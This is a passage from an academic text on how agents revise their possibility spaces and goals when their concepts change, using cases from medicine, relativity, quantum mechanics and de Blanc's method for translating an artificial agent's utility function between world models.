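The lattice alone does not determine which space an agent moves to when she hears something new. Schipper adds rules for this and joins them to the theory of belief revision by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson that Bradley also draws on. If a doctor tells a patient that she either has cuppacupitis or does not, the remark rules nothing out, but it makes her aware of cuppacupitis (an invented disease). Even a contradiction about the disease would do that. Her new space is the join of her old one and the least expressive space in which the remark can be stated:

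S(new) = S(old) ∨ S(remark)

A join can express everything that the spaces it combines can express, so in Schipper's theory an agent gains awareness and never loses it. His basic framework requires only that the agent's new space can express what she has heard, which would allow her to forget other things at the same time. Two of his conditions on awareness revision, AR1 and AR2, rule this out.

The agent can still lose beliefs. Schipper describes someone who knows of only one disease that causes chest pain, an arterial disease, and believes that chest pain would mean she has it. When she becomes aware of a second disease, cuppacupitis, her four states become eight. If she has chest pain, she now considers four of them possible, including one in which she has neither disease. Schipper also has a stricter version for knowledge, which cannot be false. In that version, the agent keeps exactly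 the states she considered possible before, each described more fully. He regards this version as a qualitative form of reverse Bayesianism.

Under these rules, a physician who went over from the four humours to modern medicine could stop believing that black bile causes illness, but he would still distinguish patients by how much of it they had, because he could refine his categories but never merge them. An agent could avoid reconceptualizing in this way, but the number of categories would grow fast. Someone who adopted ten independent two-way classifications, one after another, and kept them all would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups instead of the two that the latest classification alone would give. Dietrich assumes that forming concepts takes effort and expects agents to fit their concepts to the choices they face. This gives agents a good reason to merge categories, so a theory in which awareness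 only grows leaves out something that sensible agents do.

### A change of paradigm on a fixed list

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010; journal version 2012) presents a model that seems to cover the physician's case. An investor considers several economic models, each of which gives a probability to every state. She ranks them by plausibility and uses only the most plausible. When she receives news, she checks how probable her model had made it. If the probability is above some threshold, she conditions on the news as usual. If not, she drops the model, updates her ranking in light of the news, and switches to the model that now ranks first.

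Suppose, with invented numbers, that she finds model A plausible to degree 0.9 and model B to degree 0.1. Model A gives a financial crash a probability of 0.02 and a quick recovery after one a probability of 0.9, while model B gives them 0.4 and 0.3. Her threshold for rejecting a model is 0.05, so when a crash comes, she rejects model A. The updated weights are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for B, so she switches to B and assigns a quick recovery a probability of 0.3. If she had conditioned within model A, she would have assigned it 0.9.

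Her beliefs have changed dramatically, but her list of states has not. A paradigm in this model is a set of probabilities over a fixed set of states, and every paradigm she might adopt was available to her at the start, even if she was not using it. The physician, by contrast, did not have modern medicine in mind as a possible model, and his states did not include its diagnoses.

In Schipper's paper on confidence in the prior, the agent switched to another set of probabilities when she became aware of a second proposition. She follows a version of Ortoleva's procedure. Schipper's version does change the states, and the agent reconsiders her probabilities because of a new idea, even if no event occurs. But each new state still projects onto an old one, so no old possibility drops out.

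### Who has the finer description

In all the models with a joint vocabulary, the finer description exists, but it may belong only to the modeller. Dietrich says he does not mean that agents think of their outcomes as groups. Someone may think of "having close friends" as a single outcome, without any idea of the countless objective outcomes it covers. He also allows an agent's lists to be either the concepts she really has or an observer's hypothesis about them. An observer who is only hypothesizing can split a repartition into whatever steps are convenient. If the lists are the agent's real concepts, the split is a claim about her history, which is false if she went straight from one list to the other.

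A supporter of the two-step account might say that the agent already had implicit probabilities for the overlaps, the ones she would give if she considered them. The philosopher Isaac Levi held a similar view about belief in general. He thought epistemologists should study what a person is committed to, whether or not she is fully aware of it. In *Awareness and equilibrium*, Hill (2013) argues that this approach assumes that becoming aware of something does not by itself change a person's commitments, and he gives cases in which it seems to.

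One example is about a doctor who was a regional specialist in a disease and believed that a certain drug was likely to cure it. He moves to another hospital and does not think about the disease for two years. When a patient with the disease arrives, he remembers his old belief about the drug but no longer trusts it enough to prescribe the drug, so he refers the patient to someone more up to date. He seems to have changed his mind merely because the question came up again. The obvious alternative is that his belief lapsed during those two years, but Hill replies that this conflicts with a principle built into virtually all current models of belief.

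Hill also raises the possibility that a person's eventual commitments depend on the order in which she becomes aware of things. If so, there is no single set of beliefs she would have if she were fully aware. Dietrich's rules allow something similar. An agent can obey R2 and still find a and b equally likely in one context, b and c equally likely in another, and a more likely than c in a third. No single set of probabilities for a, b and c fits all three contexts, so the refinement step has none to uncover.

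### The product of two lists

A modeller can always build a common refinement. If W has n members and W⁺ has m, pairing each member of W with each member of W⁺ gives n × m pairs. Grouping the pairs by their first member gives back the old list, and grouping them by their second gives back the new one. This works for any two lists, even the tenant's four possibilities and the four card suits, which give 16 pairs such as "buys, rent goes up, hearts". The existence of a common refinement is therefore no evidence that the old and new lists are related.

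To get any use out of the product, an agent needs linking beliefs about how probable each new possibility is, given each old one:

P⁺(v) = Σ P(w) × P(v | w), summed over every w in W

Suppose the physician assigns a probability of 0.7 to a patient having too much black bile. If he also assigns liver disease a probability of 0.5 given too much black bile and 0.1 otherwise, his overall probability for liver disease should be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Without the figures of 0.5 and 0.1, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If he assumed that the two classifications were independent, his old beliefs would have no influence on his new ones.

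Reverse Bayesianism does not supply the missing figures, since it never determines how an old probability divides among the new descriptions. With n old descriptions and m new ones, the old probabilities fix n − 1 numbers and leave n × (m − 1) open. For four humours and 100 modern diagnoses, 3 numbers are fixed and 396 are open.

Some of the pairs are also unclear. According to modern medicine, nobody is ill from too much black bile, so "too much black bile, and liver disease" does not describe anything that could happen. The pair makes sense if its first half means that a humoral physician would diagnose too much black bile, but that is a statement about physicians, which is not quite the old possibility. Quantum mechanics may have pairs of descriptions that even this sort of reinterpretation cannot repair.

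### An agent who understands both theories

The physician might object that he does have the linking beliefs. He trained on the humours and has since read the modern textbooks, so he can estimate how many of the patients he treated for black bile had liver disease. While he is learning the new medicine, he thinks in both sets of terms, so the crossed list is his own and not just the modeller's. This objection seems right, and it makes refining and then merging a fair description of many real changes of mind, since people often understand a new theory before they give up the old one.

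But his linking beliefs came from the textbooks and from thinking again about his patients, not from his old probabilities or any rule for refinement. Two physicians with identical humoral beliefs could link them to modern diagnoses in quite different ways while both complying fully with reverse Bayesianism. Working out the links may also give him a reason to revise the 0.7 itself, as the film-goer revised her probability for a thriller once she had thought about language. The two-step account therefore shows that some reconceptualizations need no new kind of representation, but not that the rules for expansion and refinement are enough to guide an agent through them.

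The physician is also lucky to have lived through the change. A young doctor who has learned only modern medicine might inherit his case books, which list a humoral diagnosis for every patient and what helped. She would have his old beliefs on paper but none of his linking beliefs, and would have to reconstruct those by comparing the symptoms he recorded with the ones she knows. An artificial agent would be in much the same position if it received a new model ready-made while its goal was still written in the terms of the old one.

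## Two test cases from physics: relativity and quantum mechanics

Relativity and quantum mechanics are the usual examples of theories that changed the terms people use to describe the world. They are good tests of the definitions because we can work out from the equations how an old description relates to a new one. Under relativity, a goal such as "as many happy years as possible" has more than one meaning, while quantum mechanics makes it unclear whether the new possibilities form a list at all.

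### The speed of light

Steele and Stefánsson use special relativity as a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered the theory, but they could already ask whether measurements of the speed of light would always give 300,000 kilometres per second or would depend on the observer's speed. After Einstein proposed the theory and physicists accepted it, they became more confident that the result would always be the same.

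In their book, Steele and Stefánsson treat the introduction of relativity as an expansion, because it adds a theory to a list that contained only Newton's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gives a probability of 0.9 to the measured speed of light varying and 0.1 to its being constant. He then learns of relativity, which implies a constant speed, gives it a probability of 0.5, and halves his earlier probabilities. The probability of a varying speed falls to 0.45, and that of a constant speed rises to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The ratio of the first to the second drops from 9 to about 0.8, although it is still 9 within Newton's theory.

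The surprise party example had the same structure. Giving relativity any positive probability is enough to change the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson mention that the physicists came to accept relativity, but the change does not depend on their acceptance or on later evidence.

A defender of the rule can reply that "the speed of light is constant" expresses a different proposition once people know about relativity. The list of hypotheses about light would then also include "constant, as relativists understand it", with probability 0.5. The old hypothesis that the speed is constant would have probability 0.05, and the ratio between the two original hypotheses would still be 9. Steele and Stefánsson answer that a model of the agent's own perspective should take hypotheses at face value, and physicists would say that they were asking the same question before and after.

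That answer seems right for the speed of light, since an experimenter can write down the same number whichever theory she believes. The reply is more plausible for sentences about time.

### A proposition with something missing

Suppose two lamps are three light-seconds apart, a light-second being the distance light covers in one second. By the clocks on a planet at rest relative to the lamps, they flash at the same moment. A traveller is moving along the line between them at 0.8 of the speed of light. By her clocks, the time between the flashes is

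Δt′ = (vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²) = (0.8 × 3) / 0.6 = 4 seconds

Here v is her speed, c is the speed of light and Δx is the distance between the lamps. For her, the lamp ahead flashes first. According to relativity, neither she nor the people on the planet are mistaken. "The lamps flashed simultaneously" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a reference frame, the state of motion relative to which times are measured.

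The old proposition is therefore incomplete rather than coarse. The conservationist's "pear eradicated" was coarse because it covered two finer cases, only one of which could happen. "Simultaneous by the planet's clocks" and "simultaneous by the traveller's clocks" are instead answers to different questions about a single course of events, and here one is true and the other false.

A relativist also cannot recover the Newtonian proposition that two events are simultaneous by combining propositions about simultaneity in particular frames. "Simultaneous in some frame" is true of any two events too far apart for light to travel between them in the time separating them, and "simultaneous in every frame" is true only of events at the same place and time. Neither is what a Newtonian meant by "simultaneous". Each frame has a function that turns a relativistic history into a Newtonian-looking list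 of times and places, but relativity gives no reason to prefer one frame's function to another's.

This seems to make the change a reconceptualization, whereas Steele and Stefánsson call it an expansion. Both descriptions can be right at different stages. While a physicist is still undecided, she keeps all her old possibilities, including Newtonian worlds with one universal time, and adds relativistic worlds without it. At that stage she has only expanded her list. Once she drops the Newtonian worlds, nothing left on her list matches "simultaneous" as she used to understand it.

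The loss is small in everyday life, because time measurements almost match between frames that move slowly relative to each other. Someone who spent 60 years on a train moving at 30 metres per second would age about a hundred-thousandth of a second less than people beside the track.

### Sixty years or thirty-six

At high speeds, the missing frame can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent's goal is to give someone as many happy years as possible. It can keep her on the planet, where she will have 50 happy years, or send her on a journey that takes 60 years by the planet's clocks, at 0.8 of the speed of light. She would be happy throughout, but her own clock would record only

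60 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 60 × 0.6 = 36 years

| | Happy years by the planet's clocks | Happy years by her own clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at home** | 50 | 50 |
| **Travel** | 60 | 36 |

The journey is better if time is measured by the planet's clocks but worse if it is measured by hers. The designers of the old goal did not specify which clock to use because they assumed that all clocks would agree.

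The choice could lead to very different behaviour on a large scale. If the agent counts happy years by the planet's clocks, it has a reason to send happy people off at high speed, because 36 years of their lives then count as 60. If it counts by each person's own clock and has to finish by a fixed date on the planet, it has a reason to keep everyone still.

More evidence would not help, because the agent is not uncertain about any physical fact. It could average the two counts, which would give 48 years for the journey and favour staying at home, but choosing equal weights would be a new decision about what to value.

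There is a good case for using the traveller's own clock. Happiness is something she experiences, and 36 years is the only figure on which all observers agree. The figure of 60 years is the time measured from the planet. If she travels in a straight line, an observer leaving the planet at the same speed in the opposite direction would measure her journey as 164 years. Most people would probably find this argument convincing, but it depends on what happiness is and why it matters, and the agent cannot derive these from its old utility function or a rule about probabilities.

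### Words that refer to two things

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about "mass". Relativity distinguishes rest mass (or proper mass), which is the same at any speed, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. *Meaning spaces* quotes Thomas Kuhn's view that the laws physicists derive from relativity for slow-moving bodies look like Newton's laws but are not the same laws. On this view, "mass" no longer refers to what it did for Newton. A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say something similar about "the speed of light is constant". Friedman analyses relativity's effect on older terms by considering what they refer to, rather than equating their meaning with their role in a theory.

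Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, takes a position between sameness and difference. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, there is no fact about whether Newtonians were referring to rest mass or relativistic mass, and their word "mass" partially referred to both. Newtonians believed that a body's mass does not depend on its motion, which is true only of rest mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true at all speeds only of relativistic mass.

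On Field's account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. A body with a rest mass of 3 kilograms moving at 0.8 times the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 3 / 0.6 = 5 kilograms. "Its mass is more than 2 kilograms" is then true, "its mass is more than 6 kilograms" is false, and "its mass is 3 kilograms" is neither true nor false.

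The same idea shows how much of the happy-years goal is still usable. If the person could have 70 happy years at home, staying would be better by either clock, and if she could have only 30, the journey would be better by either clock. The old goal fails to settle the choice only when the figure is between 36 and 60. An agent could act on the goal when both readings agree and ask its designers about the other cases.

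This method requires a list of candidate meanings, and even for "mass" the list is debatable. According to Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein defined longitudinal and transverse relativistic masses in 1905 but later avoided the concept altogether. Petkov also disputes a common translation of a letter in which Einstein advised against speaking of a moving body's relativistic mass. If relativistic mass is not a real candidate, Newton's "mass" may have referred to rest mass all along.

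### What becomes of position and momentum

In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of all the particles determine every other fact about them. Whether these classical propositions about particles have counterparts in quantum mechanics is one question. It is easily confused with a second question, which is whether quantum mechanics provides the kind of state space that models of unawareness need, in which every state makes each proposition true or false.

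Many of the old propositions do have counterparts. "The particle is in the left half of the box" corresponds exactly to a measurement with two possible results, and quantum mechanics gives a probability for each. The same goes for "the particle's momentum is between these two values". But no quantum state makes it certain both that a particle's position lies within some limited range and that its momentum does. The spreads in position and momentum always satisfy

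Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a grain of dust that weighs a millionth of a gram and whose position is uncertain by a thousandth of a millimetre, this allows the uncertainty in its speed to be as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ metres per second. For an electron confined to an atom, the uncertainty is at least several hundred kilometres per second.

An agent can therefore keep its joint propositions about position and momentum if it makes them coarse enough. When it divides the possible positions and momenta into cells that are large compared with ħ, "the dust grain is in this cell" has a quantum counterpart that is accurate enough for almost any purpose. The match is only approximate, so the strict definition counts the change as a reconceptualization even for dust. For an electron in an atom, cells fine enough to describe a classical orbit have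 no useful counterpart.

Even the exact counterparts are about what a measurement would show. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin (1993) describes a basic quantum doctrine that measuring a property does not, in general, reveal a value it already had. If so, "the particle is in the left half" may be neither true nor false until someone measures the particle's position. But Mermin asks whether quantum mechanics requires this conclusion. Perhaps particles have definite values for all their properties, and the theory leaves those values out. In that case, the values would provide an ordinary state space.

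### The Peres–Mermin square

Mermin gives a short proof that rules out the simplest version of this idea. It concerns two particles with spin, a property that gives one of two results, +1 or −1, when someone measures it along any direction. X₁ stands for measuring the first particle's spin along the x direction, Y₂ for measuring the second particle's spin along the y direction, and so on. X₁X₂ stands for one joint measurement on both particles, whose result is the product of the two spins. Nine such measurements form a square:

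| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Y₂ | Y₁ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| X₁Y₂ | X₂Y₁ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| **Product: +1** | **Product: +1** | **Product: −1** | |

An experimenter can carry out the three measurements in any row or column together, but not all nine, because some, such as X₁ and Y₁, are incompatible. Physicists call the three measurements in a row or column a context, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality (2026)* points out that each measurement belongs to two of the six contexts. Quantum mechanics predicts with certainty that the product of the three results is −1 for the third column and +1 for the other five contexts, whatever state the particles are in.

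Suppose each of the nine measurements revealed a value that was already there, and the values obeyed the same product rules. The product of all nine values would then be +1 × +1 × +1 = +1 when calculated from the rows, but +1 × +1 × −1 = −1 when calculated from the columns, so no set of values can satisfy all the rules.

If every entry in the square is +1, every row and column satisfies its rule except the third column. Changing any entry in that column to −1 corrects the column but breaks the rule for that entry's row. None of the 2⁹ = 512 ways of filling in the square satisfies more than five of the six rules.

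Budroni, Cabello and colleagues (2021), in *Kochen-Specker Contextuality*, turn this into a test. They add the average products for the five contexts that should give +1 and subtract the average product for the third column. Fixed values can give at most 4, whereas quantum mechanics predicts 6. Their review covers tests of this prediction with trapped ions and photons. They also note that every such test needs some further assumption, because nobody can be sure that a measurement reveals the same property in a row as in a column.

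### What the square rules out

The proof assumes that the value of X₁ does not depend on whether the experimenter measures it with the rest of its row or the rest of its column. Philosophers call this non-contextuality. The physicist John Bell, who had already proved a similar theorem, immediately questioned the assumption. The two contexts require different experimental arrangements, and the result may reasonably depend on the whole apparatus.

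Mermin does not think the assumption is silly, though he accepts that it can be denied. The results for X₁ have the same statistics in both contexts. The obvious explanation is that both contexts reveal the same value, and someone who denies this has to find another explanation or treat the agreement as a coincidence.

One can also question the product rules. *Quantum contextuality in the Mermin-Peres square (2021)* argues that there may be no good reason to require the individual values to obey the same relations as the mathematical operators that represent the measurements, and that the proof fails without this requirement.

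Suppose that an agent in Steele and Stefánsson's model has the basic propositions "X₁ gives +1", "X₂ gives +1" and so on for all nine measurements. If she accepts the product rules, she has to discard all 512 combinations of truth values as inconsistent, which leaves her possibility space empty.

She can avoid this by treating "X₁ gives +1 when measured with its row" and "X₁ gives +1 when measured with its column" as separate propositions. Each context then has four possible patterns of results, since any two results fix the third. There are six contexts, so she has an ordinary Boolean space of 4⁶ = 4,096 states, each of which specifies what every joint measurement would show. This is Karni and Vierø's construction with the six joint measurements as the acts.

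So the agent can still list states in quantum mechanics, but she has to treat what looked like one question about X₁ as two. The list itself does not require the two answers to be equally probable, so she has to add that requirement separately.

### Bohm and Everett

Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics describes, and the kind of change in awareness it represents depends on who is right. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. Mermin explains that a particle's velocity depends on how the wave's phase changes around it, which depends on where all the other particles are at that moment. If the particles' positions start out with the distribution that quantum mechanics gives, they continue to follow it, and the theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics for every experiment.

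Bohm's theory is contextual, so Mermin's square does not refute it. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* uses the theory to show that proofs like Mermin's do not rule out hidden values.

An agent that moves from classical mechanics to Bohm's theory keeps every possible arrangement of the particles and divides each one according to what the wave is like. Ignoring the wave recovers the original arrangements, so for positions this is a refinement. But the old proposition about momentum splits into two, one about how the particle is moving and another about what a measurement would show. These can differ because when the phase of the wave is the same everywhere, the particle stands still, yet a measurement of its momentum can give a nonzero result.

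Hugh Everett's theory has no such particles, only a quantum state that never reduces to a single result. When someone measures X₁, the world divides into branches, and the result is +1 in some and −1 in others. "The result was +1" is now true or false only relative to a branch, just as two events are simultaneous only relative to a reference frame. If the agent's possibilities are whole universes, both results occur in the same universe, so that universe fits neither of the old possibilities. If they are locations within a universe, "I am in a branch where the result was +1" matches the old "the result was +1", and the agent recovers its old list of possibilities.

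As with the happy years, an old goal may not determine which reading to use. Suppose an agent wants at least one copy of a rare book to survive, and a quantum device will either burn the last copy or spare it. If only one outcome occurs, the book might have a 20 per cent chance of surviving. On Everett's view, it is certain to survive in some branches, with a total weight of 0.2. If "survives" means "survives in some branch", the agent's goal is certain to be met. If the goal concerns the total weight of the branches in which the book survives, little has changed.

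An agent cannot determine by experiment whether Bohm's theory or Everett's is correct as long as both make the same predictions. The agent could therefore become certain of every prediction of quantum mechanics and still not know whether it had refined its old possibilities or given them up. This uncertainty would not affect its forecasts, but it could affect how the agent responds to the book.

### Temperature without atoms

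The difficulties with momentum might seem to support de Blanc's choice of an agent whose goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. But physicists also define temperature in quantum statistics, and this definition needs only the system's energy levels and the probability of each. For a system with two levels, separated by an energy ε, it gives

T = ε / (k × ln(p_lower / p_upper))

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the two probabilities are those of the lower and upper levels. If the gap is 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the lower level is three times as probable as the upper one, the temperature is about 297 kelvin, that of a warm room. The formula does not say what the system is made of. For a gas under ordinary conditions, the general definition agrees with the classical one, which uses the average energy of the atoms' motion.

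An agent with this definition could keep regulating the temperature of its region after giving up classical atoms. This weakens the example considerably, because the quantity its designers cared about exists in both classical and quantum theory. The problem remains for an agent that has only a formula for the average energy of moving atoms. It would have to recognise that the quantum definition is the right replacement, and that the two differ near absolute zero, where quantum particles keep some energy of motion. Even Bohm's theory would not let the agent use its old formula unchanged, because in that theory a warm system can contain particles that stand still.

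Temperature was also a lucky choice of goal, because physicists had needed to carry it over to the new theory and had already worked out how. Nobody has done the same for most of what people care about.

### Betting on quantum measurements

Several writers have worked out how an agent should make decisions in a quantum world. The simplest set-up is in Pitowsky's *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements*. A bookmaker prepares a physical system and announces a list of incompatible measurements, and the agent bets on the results of all of them. The bookmaker then picks one measurement to carry out and returns the money staked on the others. The agent can bet without knowing any quantum theory, as long as they know which results are possible and which of them belong to more than one measurement.

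Each measurement has its own Boolean algebra. Pitowsky requires that the agent's probabilities for any one measurement obey the usual axioms, and that a result that belongs to two measurements have the same probability in both.

Even these rules have surprising consequences. One of Pitowsky's examples has seven measurements, each with three possible results:

- E₁, E₂ or F₂
- E₁, E₃ or F₃
- E₂, E₄ or E₆
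- E₃, E₅ or E₇
- E₆, E₇ or F
- E₄, E₈ or F₄
- E₅, E₈ or F₅

The results E₁ and E₈ never appear in the same measurement, but the agent cannot be nearly certain of both. In the third and fourth measurements on the list, the probabilities of all six results add up to 2. E₆ and E₇ contribute at most 1, because they are alternatives in the fifth measurement, so E₂, E₃, E₄ and E₅ must contribute at least 1. But E₂ and E₃ can each have a probability of at most 1 − P(E₁), and E₄ and E₅ of at most 1 − P(E₈). Hence

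2(1 − P(E₁)) + 2(1 − P(E₈)) ≥ 1, so P(E₁) + P(E₈) ≤ 3/2

An agent who is certain of E₁ cannot give E₈ a probability above 1/2. This is a form of the uncertainty principle, derived only from how the measurements overlap. If the set of possible measurements is infinite, the two rules lead to the Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities.

Much of Pitowsky's argument depends on the rule about shared results, but he admits that an agent who breaks it does not face a sure loss in a single game. He thinks she has misunderstood which game she is playing. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, are not convinced by a later version of his argument. They think he stipulates whether the probability of a result depends on what else the experimenter measures, though he accepts that this is an empirical question.

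Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty*, give a full theory of preferences. It follows Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, which had extended Savage's theory of choice to such measurements. The later paper replaces the set of states with a Hilbert space, a space of vectors in which each event corresponds to a subspace instead of a set of states. An act is a measurement with a prize attached to each result, and the agent's beliefs take the form of an operator B. The value of an act is

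U = Σ u(xᵢ) × Tr(PᵢB)

Here u(xᵢ) is the utility of the prize for result i, and Tr(PᵢB), the trace of an operator product, is the probability of that result. The formula is ordinary expected utility, except that the probabilities come from this trace.

Danilov and colleagues show that an agent has preferences of this form exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four closely resemble the classical axioms. The fifth, "no framing", requires the agent to be indifferent between two acts that differ only in how they are described. Classical agents satisfy it automatically, because they can restate every act in terms of one finest list of possibilities. A quantum agent has no such list, so Danilov and colleagues have to assume the axiom explicitly. Ahn and Ergin reject a similar axiom in their model of refinement so that an act's description can affect preferences.

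Learning also works differently. When the agent observes an event with projector P, her new belief operator is

B⁺ = PBP / Tr(PBP)

Suppose an agent is certain that a particle's spin along the z direction is +1. She then measures its spin along x and gets +1, which lowers her probability for +1 along z to 1/2. In classical conditioning, a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability, but here she loses one piece of knowledge by gaining another. *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities* makes the general point that in quantum theory even maximal information is not complete.

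Danilov and colleagues intend their theory mainly for human psychology. In their example, someone has a definite view of a fur coat's beauty, but that view becomes blurred once she thinks about the suffering of animals. She moves between perspectives that she cannot combine. This looks rather like a repartition without a common refinement, but both perspectives belong to the same Hilbert space from the beginning.

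David Deutsch and David Wallace argue from principles of rational choice that an agent who accepts Everett's theory should weight each branch by the Born rule, in effect treating the weights as probabilities. If a bet pays a prize worth 10 in branches with a total weight of 0.8 and nothing in the rest, she should value it at 8, however many branches there are. Brown and Ben Porath report that Deutsch and Wallace disagree about what their theorem means because they disagree about what probability is. Brown and Ben Porath deny Wallace's claim that the theorem justifies the principle linking degrees of belief to objective chances, and they discuss recent arguments that it is redundant.

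### Moving into a quantum space

None of these theories describes how an agent with classical beliefs should move into a quantum space. Pitowsky's gambler comes closest, since she knows no physics and treats each measurement as an ordinary bet, but she learns all the possible results and their overlaps before she assigns any probabilities. Deutsch and Wallace's agent has already accepted Everett's theory. Danilov and colleagues keep one Hilbert space throughout. They mention an agent who observes something she had given zero probability, but say only that she has to revise her beliefs in a more fundamental way.

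A simplified case shows what is missing. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.7 that a particle is in the left half of a box and with probability 0.3 that it is in the right half. It then adopts a quantum model with two basic states, L and R, and keeps these probabilities. Its belief operator is a two-by-two table of numbers, with 0.7 and 0.3 on the diagonal:

B = [ 0.7  c ; c  0.3 ]

The number c, which we can take to be real, measures how far the particle is in a combination of L and R instead of simply in one or the other. Classical mechanics has nothing that corresponds to c. It can take any value for which c² is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The new theory allows a measurement that tests for an equal combination of L and R, and the particle passes this test with probability 0.5 + c. The agent's old beliefs are therefore consistent with any probability of passing from about 0.04 to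 0.96.

If the agent set c to zero because it had always thought of the particle as being in one half or the other, it would give the new test a probability of exactly 0.5. That would be a bad guess for a particle prepared in a combination of L and R, which the old model could not distinguish from a particle in one half or the other. Past experiments might help the agent choose a better value, as long as it kept the original data and not just the classical conclusions it drew from them.

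Old utilities can carry over more easily. In Danilov and colleagues' theory, the prizes are the same whichever measurement the agent bets on, and their utilities do not depend on the Hilbert space. Apart from the question about branches, an agent that cares about a thermometer reading or the survival of a book can treat these as prizes and keep the values it gave them. But if its goal concerns the classical paths of particles, it has no prize to attach the old utility to until someone decides what in the quantum model should stand in for a path.

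## Translating one whole model into another

An agent whose goal concerns the paths of classical particles needs something to stand in for a path when it switches to a quantum model. De Blanc proposed a way to find such stand-ins automatically. He compares the two models as wholes and looks for the translation that makes them behave most alike, without assuming that any of the old possibilities survive the change.

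### A map in each direction

In de Blanc's models, the agent never sees the state directly. At each step it chooses an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The probabilities of the new state depend on the action and the previous state, while those of the reading depend only on the new state. The old and new models can have different numbers of states, but both have the same actions and possible readings, because de Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body.

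For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A holds the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Take two probabilistic maps. The first, φ, turns each new state into a set of probabilities for the old states. The second, ψ, turns each old state into probabilities for the new ones. (De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although it need not be an exact inverse.)
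2. Use each model to predict the other's movements. Translate a new state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction: ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x.
3. Compare the readings in the same way: A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.
4. Choose the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch, and give each new state v the average utility of the old states it translates into:

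U₁(v) = Σ φ(w | v) × U₀(w), summed over the old states w

(The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term. The sizes of the matrices rule it out, and de Blanc's own explanation of the terms omits it.)

He measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the model being approximated is certain of what happens next, the divergence is −ln p, where p is the probability that the translated prediction assigns to the same event. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

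De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Models with identical structure should match exactly, and models with nearly identical structure should match almost exactly. He expects the second condition to matter in practice because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. Before the agent was switched on, the procedure would translate the programmers' utility function into every other model the agent might adopt.

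### A corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc tries this out on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so D has a utility of 1 and the other cells 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, labelled 1 to 5.

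His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **New utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

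The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the new one, and the new middle cell is about half B and half C. The agent goes to cell 5, which de Blanc thinks is the intuitive answer. He allows that the agent might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

He also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That description is fair for the old cells, since B comes back as B with probability 0.85. But cell 3 comes back as itself with probability only 0.28, and is more likely to come back as cell 2 or cell 4.

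If the agent has a record of its actions and readings, it should use it to recompute its beliefs from the start in the new model instead of translating them with these maps. Suppose it started at the left end and took one step right, so it is certain that it is in B. According to ψ, it should now be about 72 per cent confident that it is in cell 2. But if it replays the step in the new model, it can be certain of cell 2. It has no such record to replay for its utilities, so they depend on φ.

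### Why no exact map exists

A longer search would not have removed the split in the middle. Suppose an exact map matched each new cell with an old one, preserving both what the agent sees and where its steps lead. Cell 1 is the only new cell from which the agent sees the left end, so it must match A. A step right leads from 1 to 2 and from A to B, so 2 must match B, and by the same reasoning 3 must match C. Starting from the right end instead, 5 must match D, so 4 must match C and 3 must match B. Cell 3 cannot match both B and C, so no such map exists.

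Probabilistic maps do not help, because every match in this argument is certain. De Blanc's total mismatch also cannot fall to zero. A step right can end in any of four cells in the new corridor, but only in B, C or D in the old one. Any prediction that goes through the old corridor is a mixture of ψ's translations of those three cells, and three translations cannot yield certain predictions of four different cells.

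An expansion may leave some new possibilities unmatched, but every old one still needs a match. Only cell 1 can match A, so by the same steps as before, B would have to go to 2, C to 3 and D to 4. But the agent sees the right end from D and not from 4, so the old corridor cannot be placed inside the new one either.

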